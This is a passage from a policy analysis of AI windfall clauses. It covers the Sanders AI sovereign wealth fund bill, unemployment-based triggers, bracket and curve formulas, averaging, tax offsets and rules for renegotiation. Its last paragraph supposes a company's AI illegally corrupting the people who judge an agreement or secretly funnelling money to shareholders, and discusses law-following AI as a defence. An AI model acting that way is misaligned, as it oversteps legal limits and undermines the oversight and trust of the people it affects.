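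The largest proposal of this kind is a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would tax AI companies in stock until the U.S. Treasury held 50% of each one. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, explains that the shares have to be new, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100.

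The tax would apply to any company whose yearly sales from AI exceed $200 million. The bill counts data centers, chips and advanced robots as AI, along with models trained using at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

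This definition does not use profit. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders described stock as far more valuable than profits. He also told the Associated Press that he was not interested in companies giving 5% of their profits back to the government. For the invented firm, 5% of profit would be $30 billion a year, more than six times what it would owe under the illustrative function. Under Sanders's bill, the Treasury would receive shares worth $6 trillion.

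The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 for every American. The payments would total about $350 billion a year. Under the bill, they cannot force a sale of the shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

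The fund's dividends would probably fall far short of $350 billion. It would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive that much. NVIDIA, the most profitable of them, returned $41.1 billion to shareholders in the year to January 2026, including share buybacks. Even the invented firm would have to pay out its entire pre-tax profit to provide 5% of $6 trillion.

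The bill would also create an extreme notch. Suppose a start-up has AI sales of $199 million and is worth $4 billion. If it sold another $2 million of services, its owners would lose half the company, or about $2 billion.

A less visible problem is that whenever a company later issued new shares, including shares for its employees, the bill would require it to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose a company already half owned by the Treasury sells shares to raise $100 billion for a data center. The private shareholders, old and new, would own half of the value the data center adds to the company, but the new investors must get $100 billion of that half. The data center would therefore have to add at least $200 billion for the existing private owners to break even. If the company borrowed the money or used past profits, $100 billion would be enough. The bill would push companies toward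 debt and would be hardest on young developers, which depend on selling shares.

Ownership also brings control. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and choose board members to promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals, even at the expense of profit. This addresses the worry about concentrated power more directly than a payment does, since a company that signs a windfall clause gives up money but keeps its freedom to act. The American Action Forum objects that companies would compete for political favor, and that representatives with the same goals on every board could end up coordinating rival firms. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. A windfall clause could avoid these objections by paying in shares without votes, but that would leave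 the firm's power unchanged.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee.

### Unemployment as the trigger

Anthropic (2026) published a framework for US economic policy in June that is based on the harm AI causes rather than the profit it generates. It sets out three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. It considers new kinds of tax only at the third level, including a higher capital gains tax, taxes on consumption, and levies on AI use measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them.

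Under this approach, the invented firm's $600 billion profit would trigger no new tax while unemployment stayed at 5%. In a severe jobs crisis, an AI company with hardly any profit could owe a levy on its tokens. Under the illustrative function, the first firm would owe money and the second would not.

Each approach therefore covers a situation that the other misses. If competition kept AI firms' profits low while their products replaced millions of workers, a profit-based clause would raise almost nothing, but a tax tied to unemployment would still take effect. If one firm became immensely rich and powerful while most people kept their jobs, only the clause would raise money.

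Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. It also recommends watching wages and labor's share of national income, since people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse. But the highest trigger is vague because Anthropic does not specify which peak counts. The official monthly US rate peaked at 14.8% in 2020, but estimates for the Great Depression reach about 25%.

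An unemployment trigger would work less well for a worldwide clause. In countries without unemployment benefits, few people can afford to stay out of work, so those who lose good jobs take worse ones and the official rate hardly rises. A clause triggered by high unemployment could miss the poorest people it was meant to help.

### The same firm in different circumstances

The table changes one fact at a time to show how the rules differ. The firm's profit is $600 billion in every column. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The last row is profit that other countries could tax, not a payment.

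| Rule | Original case | Past profit averaged $600 billion | Invested capital is $7.5 trillion | Revenue is $6 trillion | GWP is $240 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative function | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| EU contribution at 33% | 118.8 | 0 | 118.8 | 118.8 | 118.8 |
| US tax of 1919–1921 | 184 | 184 | 0 | 184 | 184 |
| Amount A | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 0 | 112.5 |

The EU treated a windfall as unexpected profit, so a firm that had always earned $600 billion would owe nothing. The US Congress of 1918 treated it as an excessive return on capital, and the OECD treats it as an unusually high margin on sales. Only the illustrative function measures a windfall by the size of a firm's profits relative to gross world product. The Sanders bill claims half of the company whether or not there has been a windfall, so the changes in the table would affect it only if they changed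 the share price.

The low figures in the first row come from the 1% rate, not from the use of GWP. If the firm's profit quadrupled to $2.4 trillion, or 2% of GWP, it would owe about $251 billion. Size is the definition in the table that best fits the worry about concentrated power, since a small firm can have a surprising profit, a high return or a wide margin without threatening anyone. Size is less suited to deciding how much a firm can pay without changing its prices or investments.

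### Reaching monopoly profit without raising prices

Monopoly profit is the extra profit a firm earns because its customers have no other supplier. A tax on this profit distorts the economy least if it gives the firm no reason to raise prices or build less.

Taxing profit does better than taxing sales because a sales tax can lead a monopolist to raise its price and sell less. Suppose a monopolist sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. Its profit is highest at a price of $60, when it sells 40 units and earns $1,600. If it must give away 20% of its profit, the best price is still $60, because the price that maximizes profit also maximizes 80% of profit. If it must instead give away 20% of its revenue, the best price rises to $62.50, and it sells only 37.5 units. A levy on tokens or computing power would have a similar effect.

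Jackson and Kanik reach a compatible result in their model of the whole economy, where taxes on production or products are distorting. Taking all of a monopolist's profit has the same effect in the model as forcing it to charge a competitive price. Under a full tax on profit, workers whose skills complement AI always end up better off after tax than under a partial one, and the advantage grows as AI improves. However, the model takes AI's productivity as given, so it does not account for whether anyone would have spent billions developing AI if they had expected to lose all the profit. That effect on investment is crucial for a promise that firms make before they have built the technology, and it favors a partial rate.

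Even a partial rate on profit can discourage investment, because accounting profit includes the ordinary return that shareholders require. Suppose a signatory above the windfall threshold could build a data center for $100 billion and earn $8 billion a year from it, the 8% return its investors require. Under the illustrative function, it would owe $1.6 billion a year, leaving a return of 6.4%, so it would not build. Under a tax with a single rate on profit above 8% of capital, the data center would raise both profit and the tax-free amount by $8 billion, so the signatory would owe no additional tax.

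Return on capital is therefore the best of these measures for targeting monopoly profit, if one can measure the capital. A clause could partly adopt this approach by deducting an ordinary return on new investment before applying the 20% rate. It would still use GWP to determine which firms were large enough to owe substantial amounts.

Most of the money from advanced AI may go to owners of capital rather than to monopolists. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that once AI can do every essential task, the scarce resource will be the physical capital it runs on, such as computers and robots. The share of income going to the owners of this capital would rise toward 100%. If thousands of firms owned the data centers, perhaps none would be a monopoly or earn close to 1% of GWP, and a windfall clause would miss nearly all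 of their income. Growiec and colleagues favor giving everyone a stake in capital, or paying everyone an income from taxes on it. They deliberately leave market structure out of their framework, so it does not show how much a particular tax would distort a monopolist's decisions.

Nayebi likewise treats public ownership as an alternative to tax and points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose governments earn money from investments. To fund Nayebi's public transfer, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation if the public receives 15% of the income from AI capital, but only 3.2 times as productive if it receives 33%. By the same formula, the figure would be about 2.4 with a public share of 50%, as in the Sanders bill, and about 1.5 with complete nationalization. Raising the share from 15% to 33% therefore lowers the required productivity more than raising it from 33% to 100%.

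A windfall clause would change the public share by less than any of these steps. If signatories received all income from AI capital and paid an average of 10% of it on top of existing taxes, the public share would rise from 15% to about 25%. AI would then need to be about four times as productive as earlier automation to pay for the same transfer.

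## Deciding how detailed the formula should be

The illustrative function has three thresholds and four marginal rates, and anyone can apply it quickly with a calculator. Drafters could make it account for more circumstances, such as uneven profits or new taxes. Each addition would bring the payment closer to what the clause's supporters would want in that situation, but it would also make the formula harder for outsiders to check and give lawyers more to dispute.

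Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, describes the same trade-off in law. Detailed rules control behavior better, but they take more effort to understand and apply, and some people will not bother to learn them. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, adds that lawmakers should look for the best amount of detail rather than the least. The simplest traffic law, for example, would set one speed limit for every road.

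One of Kaplow's examples is a complicated set of rules about which routes trucks may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers ignore the rules because they never carry such loads, and the few who carry them regularly take the trouble to learn the rules. By this reasoning, a windfall clause could be very complicated, since only a handful of firms with excellent accountants would ever apply it. However, the route rules can work even if only those few drivers understand them, whereas a windfall clause also depends on employees, journalists and intended beneficiaries noticing if a signatory pays too little. These people have much less reason to study a long formula than the firms do.

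### What people and firms understand about tax schedules

Many people misunderstand even ordinary tax brackets. In *Measuring "Schmeduling"* (2020), Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky asked Americans to estimate the income tax due at various incomes. By their estimate, about four in ten applied their own average rate to other incomes. Companies make a similar mistake. John Graham and colleagues surveyed corporate tax executives for *Tax Rates and Corporate Decision-making* (2017) and found that many firms used an average tax rate to judge new investments instead of the marginal rate.

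A manager who made this mistake at a signatory earning 2% of gross world product (GWP) would expect the firm to keep 90 cents of each extra dollar instead of 80. That would do the clause little harm, since the firm would invest slightly more and have less reason to hide profit. Mistakes by outsiders could matter more. A journalist who applied the 20% rate to the firm's whole profit would conclude that it had paid only about half of what it owed.

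A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would hire specialists, so these studies apply more to the public than to signatories. But Kaplow notes that when people report their own obligations, more detailed rules lead some of them to gather information solely to decide how best to report. A signatory calculates its own payment, so every refinement to the formula gives its accountants another detail to research for this purpose.

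Kaplow also points out that extra detail can save money if it stops people from arranging their affairs to avoid a simple rule. A rule that combines the profits of companies split from one signatory is this kind of detail. Drafters should accept it more readily than detail that only makes the payment a little fairer.

### Settling a question now or leaving it for later

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle a question in advance, from standards, which leave someone to settle it afterward. "20% of profit above 1% of GWP" is a rule, and "a fair share of any extraordinary profit" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as separate from how much detail to include. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

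Contract theory traditionally holds that the parties weigh these costs against each other (Thomas, *Rational Contract Design*, 2023). A vague term such as "best efforts" moves the expense from drafting to litigation, where a court has to choose the measure of performance (Scott and Triantis, *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, 2005).

The amount owed should follow a clear rule rather than a standard. *Designing Cost-Effective Litigation Through Contract Structure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that a court can apply a clear rule from the text of the contract alone, but has to examine the context as well to apply a standard. One example of a standard is the "material adverse change" clause in a company takeover, which can release the buyer if the target's business deteriorates badly. Such clauses are long and complex, yet leave unclear what counts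 as a change. The argument for a standard is that a windfall may never happen, so money spent on drafting a detailed rule could be wasted. But a dispute over a windfall would be so large that both sides could spend enormous sums on it, which favors a rule.

*Private Rules and Standards* argues that private drafters, unlike legislatures, benefit from rules slanted in their own favor. An exemption suggested by a signatory's lawyers therefore deserves more suspicion than one suggested by an independent drafter.

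### A fixed number of dollars or a share of GWP

When Bostrom gave $1 trillion as an example of a profit ceiling in 2014, GWP at market exchange rates was about $80 trillion. The table shows how much a threshold fixed at $1 trillion would have changed as a share of GWP.

| Year | GWP | $1 trillion as a share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About $80 trillion | 1.25% |
| 2018 | $87.2 trillion | 1.15% |
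| 2025 | $118.2 trillion | 0.85% |
| 2026 (forecast) | About $128 trillion | 0.78% |
| 2031 (forecast) | $158.4 trillion | 0.63% |

By 2026 the $1 trillion threshold had lost more than a third of its value relative to the world economy. A firm that earned $1.2 trillion that year would pay $40 billion if it owed 20% of everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative function, it would owe about $11 billion, because it would still be below the windfall threshold of $1.28 trillion.

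Most of this drift came from inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 2014 and 2025, so a threshold linked to them would have been about 1.15% of GWP in 2025, not far below its starting share. An inflation-linked threshold is easy to understand and needs no estimate of world output, but it would fail if AI made the economy grow unusually fast. If real output grew by 20% a year for five years from 2026, a threshold of $1 trillion in 2026 prices would fall to 0.31% of GWP.

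Using a share of GWP makes the clause more complicated, because the contract has to name a publisher and an edition, and the estimate may be wrong. A sensible test is whether leaving out the adjustment would cause a larger error than measuring it. Here it would, because the IMF's April forecast was for GWP to grow by 12% between 2025 and 2027, while the IMF revised its 2025 figure by only about 1% between two editions.

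### Brackets or a smooth curve

O'Keefe and colleagues mention that the marginal rate could rise smoothly instead of in steps, but they worry that outsiders would find this harder to check. Suppose the rate rises evenly from 0 at 0.1% of GWP to 50% at 10%. It then climbs 50 percentage points while profit climbs by 9.9% of GWP, so at a profit of *p*% of GWP

Marginal rate = 0.5 × (p − 0.1) ÷ 9.9

On a graph of this rate, the total owed is the area of a triangle with a base of p − 0.1 and a height equal to the marginal rate. As a percentage of GWP,

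Total owed = 0.25 × (p − 0.1)² ÷ 9.9

| Profit, % of GWP | Owed under the brackets, % of GWP | Owed under the curve, % of GWP | Marginal rate under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.091 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.606 | 24.7% |
| 10 | 1.809 | 2.475 | 50% |

Firms with profits between about 1.1% and 7% of GWP pay less under the curve than under the brackets, and firms above 7% pay more. Below 1.1%, the two amounts never differ by much more than 0.01% of GWP. Since a firm is much more likely to reach 2% than 10%, the curve would probably raise less money than the brackets. A steeper curve could match the brackets at 2%, but its rate would reach 50% at a profit of only 4.4% of GWP.

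A smooth curve removes the kinks where the marginal rate jumps, so firms have no special reason to hold profit just below a threshold. However, it also gives every firm on the curve a constant reason to even out its profits from year to year. Suppose a signatory earns 2% of GWP in one year and 4% in the next. Under the brackets, it owes a total of 0.818% of GWP, and it would owe the same if it reported 3% in both years, because the profit it moved would face the 20% rate either way. Under the curve, reporting 3% twice would cut the total from 0.475% to 0.425% of GWP, saving about $65 billion if GWP is $128 trillion.

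A curve also has no obvious point at which the windfall begins. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for ease of discussion, treating a windfall clause as triggered when the marginal rate passes 10%. This curve reaches that rate at about 2.1% of GWP, twice the threshold in the illustrative function. Any other duties that began at the trigger, such as publishing consolidated accounts, would start much later than under that function.

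Drafters should switch to a curve only if signatories bunch below a threshold so heavily that the lost payments outweigh these drawbacks. No firm's profits have come near 1% of GWP, so there is no evidence of such bunching, and brackets are the safer choice for now.

### One year's profit or an average

Suppose a signatory earns 0.5% of GWP in one year and 1.5% in the next. If the function applies to each year separately, it owes 0.004% of GWP and then 0.109%, or 0.113% in total. If the function applies to the average profit of 1%, the signatory owes 0.009% for each year, or 0.018% in total. With GWP at $128 trillion in both years, it owes about $145 billion without averaging and $23 billion with it.

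Averaging treats firms with steady and uneven profits alike, and it removes the benefit of moving profit between years within the averaging period. Under the brackets, averaging changes the amount owed only when profits cross a threshold. The signatory with profits of 2% and 4% of gross world product would owe a total of 0.818% with or without averaging.

The main drawback of averaging is delay. Suppose a firm's profit has been 0.5% of GWP for years, then jumps to 3% and stays there. If the formula uses each year's profit, the firm owes 0.409% of GWP, or about $524 billion, in the first year of the jump. With a three-year average, it owes about $97 billion in the first year, $310 billion in the second, and the full amount only from the third.

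An average also lags when profits collapse. If the same firm later earned nothing for a year, its three-year average would still be 2% of GWP, and it would owe $268 billion with no profit to pay from.

The case for averaging depends on why profits rose. If the firm only recorded some income late, its shareholders are no better off than those of a firm with steady profits, and averaging corrects for the timing. If the firm has pulled ahead of its rivals, the good year is the start of the windfall, and averaging would waive most of the payment when it was due. At the end of the second year, it may still be unclear which has happened.

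Drafters could deal with this by requiring yearly payments, then recalculating the total from average profit after five years and crediting any excess against future payments. If the firm that earned 0.5% and then 1.5% of GWP stayed at 1.5% for three more years, it would have paid 0.440% in total and would receive a credit of 0.095%, less than a quarter of what it had paid. A credit is safer than a refund because the recipient would never have to return money it had already spent. Some unfairness would remain, though, because a firm whose windfall had ended might never use the credit.

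### Different terms for each firm

Asking firms with better prospects to pay less, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, would reduce recipients' expected income. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance of earning 2% of GWP in a year and another has a 10% chance. At the illustrative rates, the expected payments are $5.4 billion from the first and $26.8 billion from the second, or about $32 billion in total. Cutting the second developer's payments to a fifth, to equalize the two firms' costs, would reduce the expected total to less than $11 billion.

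The discount might still be worthwhile if the stronger firm would otherwise refuse to sign. If the firm would certainly agree to pay one-fifth of the full amount, recipients do better by offering the discount only when the chance of it accepting the full amount is below 20%. Drafters could use this as a test, although they would have to guess how the firm's board would vote.

They would also have to estimate the firm's prospects, which the firm would know far more about. The firm would have a reason to exaggerate them, since a more promising firm would get easier terms. Kaplow cites work by Kathryn Spier showing that detailed rules can make disputes harder to settle when the outcome depends on facts that only one side knows.

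A discount could also embarrass the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the worry that signing a windfall clause implies the firm expects to become enormous, which critics may dismiss as hype and politicians may see as a reason for closer scrutiny. They reply that willingness to sign suggests weak prospects, but this reply would fail for a firm that had obtained easier terms by arguing that a windfall was likely.

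Separate terms also make the clause harder for outsiders to follow. If five signatories each had their own function, outsiders would have to track 35 numbers instead of the seven in a shared function, and firms would ask why a rival had a lower rate. If drafters offer discounts, they should base them on something public, such as the date of signing. Lower rates for early signatories would reward firms for committing while their prospects were uncertain, and nobody would have to estimate a probability.

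### An offset for new taxes

A government might tax the same windfall that the clause covers. Suppose GWP is $128 trillion, a signatory earns a profit of $2.56 trillion (2% of GWP), and its home country introduces a special 15% tax on profit above 1% of GWP. The tax would collect $192 billion. The table compares three ways to treat this tax, with figures in billions of dollars and excluding ordinary income tax.

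| Treatment of the special tax | Tax | Clause payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 192 | 267.5 | 459.5 |
| Subtract it from profit before applying the function | 192 | 229.1 | 421.1 |
| Subtract it from the clause payment | 192 | 75.5 | 267.5 |

Subtracting the tax from the payment protects the firm completely, but it gives the home country a strong reason to introduce the tax. The government would gain $192 billion at no cost to its company, and people in the rest of the world would lose most of the payment. American tax lawyers use the term "soak-up tax" for a charge designed to exploit another country's credit in this way, and US rules do not allow companies to claim a credit for one.

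O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the payment, but not a badly designed national one. That distinction would be very difficult to write into the contract in advance, so they would leave it to the independent body they recommend, which would have legal and ethical expertise. After a government passed a tax, a signatory could petition this body for full or partial relief.

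Such a body would need clearer instructions than "an appropriate tax". O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* contrasts two American cases about publishing contracts. One court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the industry had standards for judging the marketing. Another refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on a contract renewal, because it had no standard for judging those efforts.

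The contract could instruct the body to give credit only for the share of a tax that the government spends abroad. If the home country spent a quarter of its $192 billion on people in other countries, the firm would get a credit of $48 billion and would still owe about $220 billion. Governments could try to relabel existing foreign aid, so only spending above the earlier level should count. Scott and Triantis point out that a contract can set the burden and standard of proof. The clause could require the signatory to prove its case with clear evidence, and to keep paying in full until the body decides.

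In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a limit on combined taxes and clause payments, which would be simpler. If the limit were 50% of pre-tax profit, the firm in the example would get no relief, because ordinary income tax at 21%, the special tax and the full clause payment would together take about 39%. A high limit would reassure investors about the worst case without requiring anyone to judge each new tax.

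Drafters should add a more detailed offset only when a government has passed, or is about to pass, a tax aimed at the same profits. Before then, they cannot know the tax's base, rate or purpose. The contract can name the body and set out its instructions from the start, and leave the calculation until there is a tax to consider.

### Who may change the numbers

Adding detail cannot prepare a contract for circumstances nobody has imagined. O'Keefe compares the problem to rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has, since the parties don't know which outcomes are possible. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* proposes that the parties agree in advance to be bound by some later decisions, within limits they also set in advance.

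A signatory could not rely on general contract law to excuse it from the clause. American courts can excuse a party if an unexpected event makes its promise impracticable, but higher costs are rarely enough. In one standard example that O'Keefe quotes, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price. War then closes the Suez Canal, which makes the voyage 3,000 miles longer, but the shipowner still has to complete it. A signatory would have an even weaker excuse, because the clause was written specifically for a windfall.

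A review clause could let the parties adjust the thresholds and rates, but it could also become the easiest way for a signatory to avoid paying. For a firm with profits of 2% of GWP, a seemingly small technical change, raising the windfall threshold from 1% to 2% of GWP, would cut the payment by 91%, from $268 billion to $24 billion. O'Keefe warns that renegotiation is risky when one side has become much more powerful since the agreement, and a firm earning more than 1% of world output would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world.

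The simplest protection is to limit when the formula can change. The parties could review the numbers every five years, but only while every signatory's profits were below, say, 0.5% of GWP. A firm that foresaw a windfall might still press for a weaker formula at the last permitted review, so changes should take effect only five years later. If a firm won such a change when its profits were 0.4% of GWP, and its profits then doubled every year, it would still pay under the old numbers for its first three years above the windfall threshold.

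The clause could also limit the size of each change. If no threshold or rate could move by more than a tenth of its current value at one review, the windfall threshold could rise only from 1% to 1.1% of GWP. The firm with profits at 2% of GWP would then save about 9% of what it owes, instead of 91%.

What happens if talks fail matters as much as who takes part. A duty to negotiate usually doesn't include a duty to agree, so a signatory could stall. O'Keefe suggests making the stronger side pay heavily if negotiations fail. That would discourage the signatory from stalling, but the recipient would profit from failure and might refuse every reasonable proposal. It seems better to keep the existing numbers in force until both sides agree to change them, so that neither gains from delay.

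Increases should require the signatory's consent, because a board cannot estimate the cost of a promise if someone else can raise the rate. Reductions should require the consent of both the recipient and an independent panel. O'Keefe's survey of ways to settle disputes suggests using an expert to settle technical questions quickly, such as how to adjust the thresholds after statisticians change how they measure GWP, and arbitrators for bitter disputes over whether a change is valid. Arbitrators' awards are directly enforceable, whereas enforcing an expert's decision may require a further court or arbitration case. The contract should name an institution to appoint these people, because anyone chosen at signing may be dead or retired decades later.

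A signatory could still try to weaken the clause by pressuring the recipient to amend their agreement, for example by offering a large payment now in exchange for lower rates later. Contract law usually lets the two parties amend an agreement whenever both want to, and they usually cannot give up that right. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a possible defense, which they take from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. A charity's charter can give an outside party, called a contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the charity's managers and sue them if they fail to advance its purpose. If the recipient's charter included such a right and was hard to amend, the contract plaintiff could challenge a bad bargain that both parties had accepted.

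A very powerful signatory might also bribe or threaten the people who decide. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the signatory in court. *Law-Following AI 3* proposes building AI agents that obey the law, so that a company's AI could not illegally corrupt the people judging an agreement or secretly earn money elsewhere and pass it to the company's shareholders. Neither measure would prevent legal influence, such as offering panel members well-paid jobs once they leave, so the contract should bar them from working for any signatory for several years afterward.
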